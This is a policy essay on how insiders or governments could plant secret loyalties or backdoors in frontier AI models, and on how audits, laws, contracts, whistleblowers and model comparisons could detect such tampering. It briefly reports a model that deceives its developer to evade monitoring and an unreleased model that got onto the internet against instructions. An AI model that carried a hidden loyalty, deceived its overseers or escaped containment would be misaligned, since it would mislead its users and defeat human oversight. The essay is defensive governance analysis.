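Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, Accenture's AI business Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An Accenture employee who found evidence against Anthropic's leadership would endanger this much larger business relationship as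 well as the audit fee.

An auditor that refuses payment from a company still depends on it for access. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, and METR takes none for its risk assessments. METR can afford this because it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies provide access and free use of their models. In its report on rogue deployments, METR wrote that its reliance on good working relationships had affected the design of the exercise. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

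There is some evidence that evaluators can criticise a company and keep their access. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that a survey of staff provided little evidence about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any company is publicly known to have given an outside evaluator before. But saying that a survey was too small is a much milder criticism than publicly accusing a chief executive of tampering with a model, and this case does not show that an evaluator could make such an accusation and keep its access.

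Brundage and colleagues want the companies to stop paying their auditors directly, and would require this at AAL-3. They note that financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. With so few frontier companies, a specialist AI auditor could hardly stay below that. The companies could instead pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to hire and assign auditors. Companies would then neither choose nor directly pay their auditors, so they could not reward a lenient one with more work.

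It is harder to settle who should control publication, since some secrets are legitimate. Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need approval to publish, while those in the upper two don't and can publicly challenge redactions. At OpenAI, Transluce can't publish anything about models that only OpenAI's staff use, though its full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee. If one of those models had a secret loyalty and was helping to train the next public model, customers would depend on the committee to act.

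Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research explaining that, under its terms, it can't publish what employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the report. But if an engineer says that a senior executive asked for the drone examples, OpenAI would decide whether to confirm an accusation against its own leadership. Apollo Research does have the right to say that OpenAI declined. A relying party should look for such statements first, because they show where the auditor reached the limit of what the company would allow.

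### Who audits the auditors?

A ministry can't easily tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, because much of the evidence is secret. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. A government would give final approval to its standards. Its inspectors could read an unredacted audit and tell the ministry whether the evidence supported its conclusions, without revealing the company's secrets.

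*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim et al., 2025) gives another reason to create a permanent body. It argues that merely writing more standards can do harm, because inconsistent standards multiply and companies ignore them, and that AI changes too quickly for any fixed set to remain adequate. A standing board could keep revising the audit methods. It could also require auditors to examine the whole development process as well as the finished product, as any search for a secret loyalty would have to.

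The AI Evaluator Forum has already published a common standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. Transluce has promised to use the standard to describe the conditions it worked under, but no inspectors check whether evaluators comply. A board with real authority could also adopt a financial auditing rule that Brundage and colleagues recommend. Auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, so companies would have much less to gain from refusing.

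A board might make auditing worse if it wrote a detailed checklist now, because nobody yet has a reliable method for finding secret loyalties. The checklist could oblige auditors to run weak tests and let companies advertise that they had passed. It might also be hard to find board members who know the subject but have never worked for, or held shares in, one of the companies. It would be safer to begin with rules about access, payment and disclosure, where other industries have long experience, and let auditors choose their technical methods.

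### The auditor as a new insider

Companies object, with good reason, that every outsider with deep access is another person who could steal secrets or tamper with a model. A foreign state that would bribe an engineer might also bribe an auditor, who may earn less and know the secrets of several companies. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

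Auditors can also be easier to attack than the companies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) describes precautions that are fairly strict for a small nonprofit. Staff must log in from approved devices that run only approved software, and researchers can see transcripts only from models they have permission to study. But a company that an intelligence service is likely to attack can reasonably doubt that any nonprofit is ready to hold its model weights.

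If auditors work on site, the weights and data never leave the company, which answers much of this objection. But auditors who use the company's computers in its offices are easy to watch. A chief executive who saw that an auditor had opened the procurement examples would have time to prepare an explanation or delete some messages. The company still needs a record of what auditors open, in case one of them is a spy. It could send that record to the board's own inspectors, and let management see it only after the audit or when there is evidence of a leak.

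Brundage and colleagues describe a more technical solution, in which auditors run tests inside a sealed computing environment that hides the company's secrets from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in production.

Vetting also helps, and the company doesn't have to do it. The staff who inspected Huawei's equipment in Britain worked for a centre that Huawei owned, but they needed government security clearances, so nobody had to take Huawei's word that they were trustworthy. Clearances suit customers who trust the government that issues them. A foreign ministry might prefer vetting by a multinational standards board. As another precaution, METR and Anthropic already keep the embedded team's work from the rest of METR. This limits what a leak could reveal, but also means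 fewer colleagues can check the team's conclusions.

The best way to keep outside auditors from adding to the risk of tampering is to give them, like internal auditors, read access only. In the earlier calculation, 20 people at a company could each change a model alone, and there was a 9.5% chance that at least one of them was willing to tamper. Adding six auditors with the same power, and the same 0.5% chance each of being compromised, would raise this to about 12%. If the auditors can only read, it stays at 9.5%, and tampering becomes riskier for the other 20.

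Auditors can usually run their experiments on a copy of the model in an isolated environment, and the company can destroy the copy afterwards. The main exception is a test in which an auditor submits a harmful change to see whether reviewers catch it. In such a test, someone other than the auditor should keep a sealed list of the planted changes and confirm before release that none remains.

An auditor with only read access could still leak information, and a corrupt one could tell an accomplice which records nobody checks. Companies therefore have good reason to be strict about weights and architecture, where a leak could do great damage and supervised access is often enough for an audit. They have much less reason to withhold the log of changes, the approvals and the final post-training data from a vetted auditor on site. Someone could in principle hide a backdoor in the architecture too,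 but the bribed engineer and the chief executive in the drone example would both have left traces in the data.

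## What can governments require, and who checks them?

An auditor can examine only what a company agrees to show, unless a government requires more. Governments also buy AI models, and a large customer can demand evidence that no law requires. But a government might want a model to be secretly loyal to it. In one version of the drone example, the company's home government asked for the slanted advice, and that government has more power over the company than any auditor does.

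### Rules in force and adopted

Several American states have acted before Congress. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new rules, describes four state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which came into force in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report any critical incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Connecticut's law is narrower, covering internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers.

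Requiring a company to publish a framework addresses insider threats only to the extent that the framework does. A company could promise that nobody, including executives, can change training data without a second approval, and outsiders could then hold it to that promise. But it could also promise much less. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, for example, does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders. An auditor who checked only for compliance with such a standard could report no problems without considering many of the people best placed to tamper with a model.

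Incident reports depend on what the company knows and admits. A regulator could learn from them that the security team had caught an engineer tampering, but a chief executive who had ordered the tampering would be unlikely to report it.

IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes independent audits as the main difference between the Illinois law and those of California and New York. The audits are the most promising provision in these laws for a customer who doubts a company's own account. But they don't start until 2028, and they can cover the models that companies are building now only if the companies keep the records.

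Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models have committed to sharing reports on each model's safety and security with the EU's AI Office, as Pistillo and colleagues note. The companies write these reports themselves, so the reports are no better than other company documents as evidence against a chief executive. But the AI Office doesn't answer to the American government, which would matter to a European ministry that feared American pressure on the company.

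### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), one page long. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. This sequence is sensible because the outsiders would examine controls that the company had already built and checked.

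The accord's wording does little to address tampering. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the promise to monitor models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and to ensure that they don't hack other systems. The word "like" could cover secret loyalties, but nothing obliges a company to monitor for them. The general aim is that each company's technology "behaves as intended". That would rule out a secret loyalty that an engineer built into a model, but not one that the chief executive ordered, because the model would be doing what the person in charge had intended.

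According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, and the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." If Congress codifies them, it could cover tampering by replacing "as intended" with a requirement that the company disclose whose interests it has trained a model to serve.

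### What the FRONTIER Act would reach

The federal bill with the most detailed published wording is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Among other things, it would have to explain in the framework how it protects nonpublic weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer".

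Those words cover tampering as well as theft, but they refer to weights. The bribed engineer in the drone example added examples to the training data without touching the weights, and the company then changed the weights itself in an authorised training run. A regulator might read the phrase broadly enough to include this, but a company's lawyers could reasonably disagree. The word "unauthorized" is also a problem if the culprit is a chief executive, who can authorise almost anything.

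The bill defines a "critical safety incident" to include "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights. This doesn't require harm, so a company could not justify failing to report tampering by arguing that it hurt nobody. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. That might include a loyalty that an engineer had inserted, if it also increased catastrophic risk. This part of the definition fits badly if the model serves the developer's leaders.

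Catastrophic risk has a narrow definition. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as help make a weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A model that steered ministries towards slightly worse drones would almost certainly not qualify. A secretly loyal model that turned an army's systems against the army might, because it would be evading a user's control.

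The bill also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so a company that altered a model at the government's lawful request would not have to treat the resulting danger as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion is defensible, since Congress may not want a safety regulator to second-guess military operations.

| What the July bill covers | Engineer who evades approval | Chief executive who orders the change | US government that requests it |
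|---|---|---|---|
| **"Unauthorized modification" of weights** | Yes for direct edits, unclear for training data | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| **Deception of the developer** | Yes, if it raises catastrophic risk | Doubtful | Doubtful if the leadership agreed |
| **Catastrophic risk** | Only for very large harms of the listed kinds | Only for very large harms of the listed kinds | Not if the activity is lawful |

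The bill could close much of this gap with a modest rewording that covers "secret or unauthorised" changes and protects training data, code and rewards as well as weights.

Large developers would also need an annual outside audit of whether they had followed their frameworks. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, although the developer could pay for the audit. For "very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, licensed verifiers would assess whether the framework was adequate. The adequacy check is more promising against insiders, because a verifier could object to a framework that didn't address them.

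Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but warns that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. Against tampering, the records are the more urgent need, because a verifier without a record of the training data could do little more than test the finished model.

### The prospects in Congress

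By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers in November. In early December, lawmakers still had not agreed on the core of a law, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Proposals include continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for stopping dangerous systems.

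Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not yet agreed to her changes. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These audits could help expose tampering by examining who had instructed the AI systems.

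She would also let states keep stricter laws. The July version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The technology industry wants one national standard. CCIA, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, but that figure depends on its own assumptions. Companies have a fair complaint if 50 states demand 50 different reports. But state regulators don't answer to the president, so weakening them would remove one of the few checks on the federal government if it pressured a company.

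Congress needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override a presidential veto, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Democrats will have at least 259 and 56, so they would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports might win that much support. Adding tampering to the definition of an incident would probably be easier than passing a separate law about it.

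A reporting duty can backfire if it punishes companies for what they report. Timothy Laseter, a professor of practice at the University of Virginia's business school, fears that companies might hide problems if they expected a report to trigger penalties or a shutdown. Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* quotes him and describes a colleague's comparison with product recalls, which combine incentives to disclose a defect with consequences for hiding it. The same approach would suit tampering by an employee. A company that promptly reported that an engineer had built a secret loyalty into its model could receive lenient treatment, while one that quietly repaired the model and left customers with corrupted work would face a heavy penalty. Leniency for the company shouldn't extend to an executive who had ordered the tampering.

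### Disclosing how much AI agents decide

Neither the state laws nor the July bill clearly shows how many people a tamperer would have to persuade. Apollo Research has proposed a form of disclosure that would help, although its main concern is that people could lose control of AI. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed rules mostly do not require companies to disclose how far AI agents have taken over the work, review and decisions involved in building new models. They call this process "handoff".

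One proposal would have a federal body called CAISSI, apparently the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the Commerce Department, write a common standard. Companies now choose their own measures. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task while people supervise and approve the result.

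An average like that can hide a project that AI agents run almost entirely by themselves. If a company has ten research projects of equal size, and agents lead every task in one of them and none in the others, the company would truthfully report 10%. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want figures for each type of task, with a warning wherever agents lead a whole line of research. They also want companies to disclose how much computing power agents can use without approval.

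Companies would list which major decisions, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model, only people may make, and describe any of these that an agent made anyway. They would also plant flawed proposals and count how many of them people rejected. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions, but it has not said which ones. Finally, the standard would include tests of the people who review agents' work, like those already used on airport screeners.

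The list of decisions reserved for people may be the most useful disclosure for someone worried about a disloyal chief executive. If a company reported that AI agents could select training data and approve a release, its chief executive might be able to tamper with a model without a human accomplice. The disclosures would help a regulator decide which companies to examine first, though they wouldn't show whether anyone had done so.

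Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to the government, publicly, or both. If companies reported only in confidence, a government that wanted a secretly loyal model would learn from the reports which few people it had to pressure, a drawback they don't discuss. Sending the same report to Congress and publishing the main figures would make that knowledge less useful.

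They also want outsiders to check the reports. In the outside assessment they consider the most extensive so far, redactions hid most of the decisive evidence from readers, and a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through. Apollo Research would probably get more work from such a rule, but the redactions are a good reason not to rely on voluntary reports alone.

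Others have made similar proposals. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring companies to report levels of automation. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework with much the same aim from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

### What a government can demand as a customer

Government agencies have quickly come to depend on a few models. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, signed agreements for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The Pentagon made agreements with four frontier companies that year, each worth up to $200 million. Staff use the models to summarise bills and draft memos. If thousands of offices use the same model, a slight bias in which option it lists first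 could influence many decisions.

Tampering with a model is more dangerous when a military uses it. The foundation's examples are a model that overlooks intelligence incriminating the principal it secretly serves, and a backdoor that makes an agent refuse to carry out a strike. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. An agency is more likely to notice sabotage, because a subverted model may do excellent work on everything that doesn't affect its principal.

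Before relying on a model, an agency needs to know exactly which version it will use, who can change that version afterwards, and who could have changed it during training without independent approval. Testing can't fully answer any of these questions, so the agency should settle what it can in the contract. The following terms would be reasonable.

| Contract term | What the agency gains | What could still go wrong |
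|---|---|---|
| **A fixed version, with notice before any update** | It can test the model its staff will use | The supplier could break the promise if the model runs on its servers |
| **The agency runs the model on its own computers** | The supplier cannot change the model in use | Agency staff might change it |
| **A vetted official can read the log of changes and approvals** | Unapproved changes become easier to find | A chief executive's change may have the usual approvals |
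| **Prompt notice of suspected tampering** | Staff can stop relying on corrupted work | Nobody may have noticed the tampering |
| **The right to send in an auditor** | Someone can question staff about who requested a change | The agency's own government may be the culprit |

An agency that uses a fixed version of a model may also have to wait for urgent security repairs. A contract could let the supplier repair the software around the model immediately but require the agency to test any change to the weights before using it.

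The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill from July, would require developers of certain powerful systems to retain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. That ability would be useful if someone discovered that a model had a secret loyalty, but a military customer might not want a supplier to be able to shut down a model during an operation. If the supplier must keep a switch, the contract could require a second key, held by the customer, to use it except in an emergency. The contract should allow the switch only to slow or stop the model, not to change it by loading different weights.

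Governments can also do things that ordinary customers can't. Banerjee and Aarne want teams from the US intelligence agencies to test AI companies' security, and private specialists to test whether they can poison frontier models. They also recommend voluntary technical guidance from NIST and a centre where companies and security agencies could share information about threats. An intelligence agency may well find weaknesses that a small nonprofit would miss, but it would also learn how to exploit them. Each company should therefore receive the full findings, and someone outside the intelligence agencies should check that the company has fixed the weaknesses.

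### Buying from several suppliers

Using several models protects an agency best when a decision depends on a majority of them. Suppose an agency asks models from three companies to compare the same bids. Each model has a 1% chance of secretly favouring one particular bidder, and the three risks are independent. The chance that at least two favour that bidder is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

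An agency that followed the majority would therefore reduce its risk from 1% to about 0.03%. These numbers are illustrative, and assuming independence is optimistic. All three companies might collect the same poisoned web pages, or use one model to write training data for the others. The home government might pressure all three. If there were a 0.5% chance of such a shared cause, the total risk would be about 0.53%, nearly all of it from the shared cause. Adding a fourth or fifth supplier with the same weakness would hardly reduce that risk.

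Using several suppliers can increase the risk when one disloyal model is enough to do damage. If three models can each read secret files or write code for a sensitive system, and each has an independent 1% chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. An agency should therefore use several models to check a judgement, but give as few as possible access to secrets and critical software. Honest models sometimes disagree, so a person should examine the reasons before the agency suspects anyone.

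A model from another country might escape pressure from the home government, but the agency may be unable to inspect its developer. If the developer publishes the weights, the agency can run the model on its own isolated computers, prevent updates and examine the model's internal workings. It still can't question the developer's staff or check the training data against a log, so it would learn little about who made each decision in training.

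Official tests can find some problems in such a model. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias, such as favouring the Chinese Communist Party, fairly easy to detect. Passing the tests would be much weaker evidence against a backdoor that needed a secret phrase. Even if the model passed every test, the agency could reasonably use it for a second opinion on public documents but keep it away from classified material. With a domestic closed model, the agency might instead be able to see the company's records but not the weights, and would have to judge which it needed more.

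### A government that wants the loyalty for itself

The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the US government has many ways to pressure AI companies. The Commerce Department controls export licences for chips, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can bring antitrust cases, and agencies decide whose products to buy. Yet the foundation finds that every institution now positioned to evaluate frontier models is part of the executive branch, so it proposes creating an evaluator outside that branch.

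The executive may not have to ask for a secret loyalty. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, who develop the argument for the foundation, think a company might bias its model unprompted if it expected faster approval or a better contract. They also see a danger in evaluators' access to models. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let a Commerce Department centre assess early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Such tests could catch foreign tampering, but they could also let officials influence a model's answers by objecting to them before its release.

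Administrations of both parties have pressed companies in ways that make this fear credible. The Biden administration pressed social media platforms to remove posts it considered misinformation, while officials publicly discussed changing the law that limits the platforms' liability. Two courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was unconstitutional. In November 2026, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after he resigned in a scandal. Lau and colleagues report that the board had said it did not intend to bring him back, but that President Trump and Vice President Vance then pressed the directors.

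The two episodes suggest that a president can influence a powerful company without a formal order, and that the company may do what he wants. Neither episode involved altering a model.

The foundation's claim that the executive has every incentive to catch a model loyal to a company is less convincing. Officials may want a company's goodwill or have a financial interest in it, and these ordinary conflicts of interest could weaken the search for company loyalties too. For example, House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions on chip exports, though an open inquiry is not proof that they did.

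People and agencies within the executive also have different interests. The army may fear a model loyal to an intelligence agency, and a new president has good reason to look for one loyal to the previous president. So there is some incentive to look for loyalty to the executive, but it is weak and unreliable. It would be weakest when a sitting president wanted a loyal model and had loyal people running the agencies that could detect it, which is also when the search would matter most.

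### Who could check the executive?

The foundation wants Congress to authorize the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to test models that the government uses. Dillingham and colleagues suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment as an alternative. Either body could report to members of both parties, which would make it harder for a president's allies to bury a finding. When the president's opponents control a chamber, as they will from January 2027, they also have a strong motive to investigate.

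That motive may disappear when the president's party controls both chambers, so the minority party should have its own right to request a test. The president could also veto a law creating the evaluator, or refuse the evaluator access to models on classified networks. Congress might avoid a veto by attaching the evaluator's powers to a bill the government cannot do without. Access to classified models is harder to secure, and testing the commercial version would not reveal changes made only to a military version.

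A legislative evaluator would also face the same technical limits as everyone else. Dillingham and colleagues argue that companies could resist pressure by credibly saying that outsiders would detect any hidden objective. Nobody can honestly promise that yet, because no existing test rules out a secret loyalty. The evaluator would need the training data, the log and the right to question staff. Even then, a chief executive could say only that an altered model might be discovered, though that may be enough to deter a cautious official.

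Courts are better at stopping a public order than a secret request. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders restricting dangerous models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Congress would receive every order. These are good protections for a company that wants to resist, but they don't protect the public if the company has agreed to a secret government request, because the company won't sue and nobody else knows about the request.

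Inspectors general investigate federal agencies from within and report to both Congress and the agency's head. They could look for an official's request in the agency's messages, which an auditor at the AI company would never see. But the president can remove the inspectors general of the main departments, so they are more useful against a rogue official than against the president.

IAPP described the June draft of the FRONTIER Act as relying on outside verifiers licensed by states. In the July version, an Under Secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary would grant and revoke their licences. Applicants would have to show "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", but the licensing provisions don't require independence from the government. The executive branch would therefore have the power to revoke the licence of a verifier that accused it of tampering.

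This is in tension with the foundation's own argument. In *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, the foundation's researcher King calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier risks. The two positions are compatible if federal verifiers deal with dangers such as biological weapons and someone else checks for loyalty to the executive. The bill also lets state attorneys general choose to receive certain reports and referrals, which would give some of the evidence to officials the president can't dismiss. Congress could go further by having a bipartisan board decide whether to revoke a licence.

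Nonprofits can already test the commercial models that congressional offices use. The foundation argues that regular outside testing would make it more noticeable if a company later shut the testers out. Evaluators in other countries have less reason than American ones to overlook a model's loyalty to the US government, though they may be less eager to find loyalty to their own. For the model that compares drone bids, a panel of evaluators from countries with competing manufacturers would be harder for any one government to influence, provided the company showed all of them the same evidence.

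## What can the public rely on?

Most of the people a secret loyalty could harm are members of the public, who cannot read a company's logs or send in an auditor. Nearly everything they learn comes from the company, auditors it admitted, or a government that may have its own reasons to keep quiet. Four kinds of evidence depend less on the honesty of those parties: published documents that anyone can compare with a model's behaviour, employees who speak out, comparisons between rival models, and mathematical proof of how a company trained a model.

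In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 59% had little or none. Asked about the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively, 62% had little or none. About a thousand AI experts gave fairly similar answers (55% and 53%), so the distrust is not due only to knowing little about AI. Pew recruits its respondents by random sampling, which makes the figures a good guide to what US adults thought at the time. But the questions were about AI in general, not tampering, and they measured only people's confidence, which can be low in a company with excellent controls or high in one whose chief executive has altered the model.

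### What companies publish

AI companies publish risk reports, system cards (which describe a new model and its test results) and, in some cases, the written rules they use to train a model. The rules are the most useful against tampering because outsiders can compare the model's behaviour with them. If a company has promised that its model treats politicians even-handedly and a user catches it favouring one, either the model is faulty or the company has broken its promise, and the company can't easily defend the bias as product policy.

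This works best for a loyalty that is frequent and obvious in a model's answers, whoever inserted it. A slight preference is much harder to notice, because each user sees only a few answers and any one of them may look reasonable. Users also can't test the models that a company keeps for its own staff.

Risk reports and system cards are weaker evidence because the company decides what goes into them. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Publishing everything wouldn't solve this, because some details are legitimately secret and others mean little to non-experts.

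The law does not yet give the public much to rely on. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of using their models internally, but the reports go privately to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An earlier version of the bill would have made them public, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. One adviser reviews them, and the law sets no minimum for what they must contain. Companies can also delay voluntary disclosures. Transformer reports that OpenAI waited at least ten weeks to reveal that an unreleased model had got onto the internet and posted test results publicly, against instructions.

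A company could make its publications more useful by adding one sentence to each system card: "We have not trained this model to favour any person, company or government, except as listed here." A disloyal chief executive could sign this statement even if it were false, but it would be on record if the truth came out. At a listed company, it might also expose the chief executive to a claim of misleading investors.

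### Employees who speak out

Staff may know things that no published document reveals. In the drone example, the manager asked by the chief executive to add the slanted examples could tell a regulator or a newspaper. So could a member of a small group who lost their nerve, or an engineer who noticed a colleague's odd changes. Employees are less likely to report a company-wide policy that they regard as ordinary business.

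Employees who speak out can put their money and jobs at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 it dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and gave another reason, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that retaliation is almost impossible to prove in such cases, and that everyone still at the company will have noticed the dismissal.

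Ordinary US whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Whether tampering is illegal is less clear. The law on computer misuse applies more readily to an engineer than to a chief executive, so a subordinate who reports the chief executive could have less protection than one who reports the engineer. Employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, are also protected if they report suspected fraud against shareholders. A concealed loyalty might qualify as such fraud, but an employee who reported one would risk their career if it did not.

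SB 53 goes only slightly further. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out the engineer who works on procurement advice. They must have reason to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and biased advice about drones would hardly count as a catastrophic risk. The act protects reports to officials and within the company, but not to the press. Its best feature for this purpose is an anonymous internal reporting channel at large developers. Reports go to officers and directors every quarter, but the company doesn't have to send an officer any report that accuses them.

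The EU's whistleblower directive is broader in some respects. It covers contractors, and an employer that dismisses a whistleblower has to prove it had a legitimate reason. It can also protect people who go public because they reasonably believe the responsible authority is colluding with the wrongdoer, which matters if a government asked for the loyalty. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act. However, the directive covers only breaches of EU law and doesn't override the protection of classified information. An engineer dismissed in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it.

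The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress, would cover current and former employees and contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect reports of "security vulnerabilities", meaning lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire AI technology or let someone steal or hack it. It would also protect reports that a company broke federal law on AI or failed to respond to a specific danger to the public. None of these categories clearly covers tampering by a trusted insider, but Congress could fix that by also protecting reports of secret or unauthorised changes to a model. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported that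 the draft FRONTIER Act released in June also contained whistleblower protections.

None of these laws would help much with a classified government request. An employee who told a newspaper about one could be prosecuted, and the lawful alternatives are to report it to officials.

### Fewer people to speak out

Stronger legal protection for whistleblowers will achieve less if fewer people know anything worth reporting. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 10% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If only two know, it is 19%. Legal protection that doubled each person's chance to 20% would raise the overall chance to 99% with 20 people, but to just 36% with two. The real figures would probably be lower, since a plotter chooses accomplices who seem unlikely to talk.

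A chief executive who wanted to tamper with a model would still need some human help, but probably from fewer people than before, because AI agents are doing more of the work at AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, and that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people did little except set the direction.

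Having people approve the final training data therefore helps catch errors and also creates potential witnesses to deliberate tampering. A company that replaces ten human reviewers with one person and a very accurate AI monitor may catch more mistakes, but the public may be less likely to hear about tampering.

### Comparing rival models

Anyone with a few customer accounts can compare models from different companies without asking the companies for anything. Such comparisons help distinguish a secret loyalty from a preference that a model picked up from the public web. Rival models will have been trained on much of the same web text, so they should share such a preference. If one model favours a drone manufacturer and the others don't, the cause is more likely to be something its developer did.

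A university or newspaper could afford the test. If one model chooses the manufacturer 55% of the time and rival models choose it 50% of the time, about 1,600 comparisons with each model would usually reveal the difference. The test works equally well no matter who inserted the preference. Like other tests of a finished model, though, it can't show who did it, and it would miss a loyalty whose trigger the testers didn't include.

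Rival companies have the skill to run such tests and a commercial reason to publish the results. Their accusations would be self-serving, but that matters little if they also publish the questions so that others can repeat the test. A rival has less incentive to publish if it fears what the accused company might find in return. Rivals may also become less able to find anything if one company gets far enough ahead to hide a loyalty from everyone else's tools.

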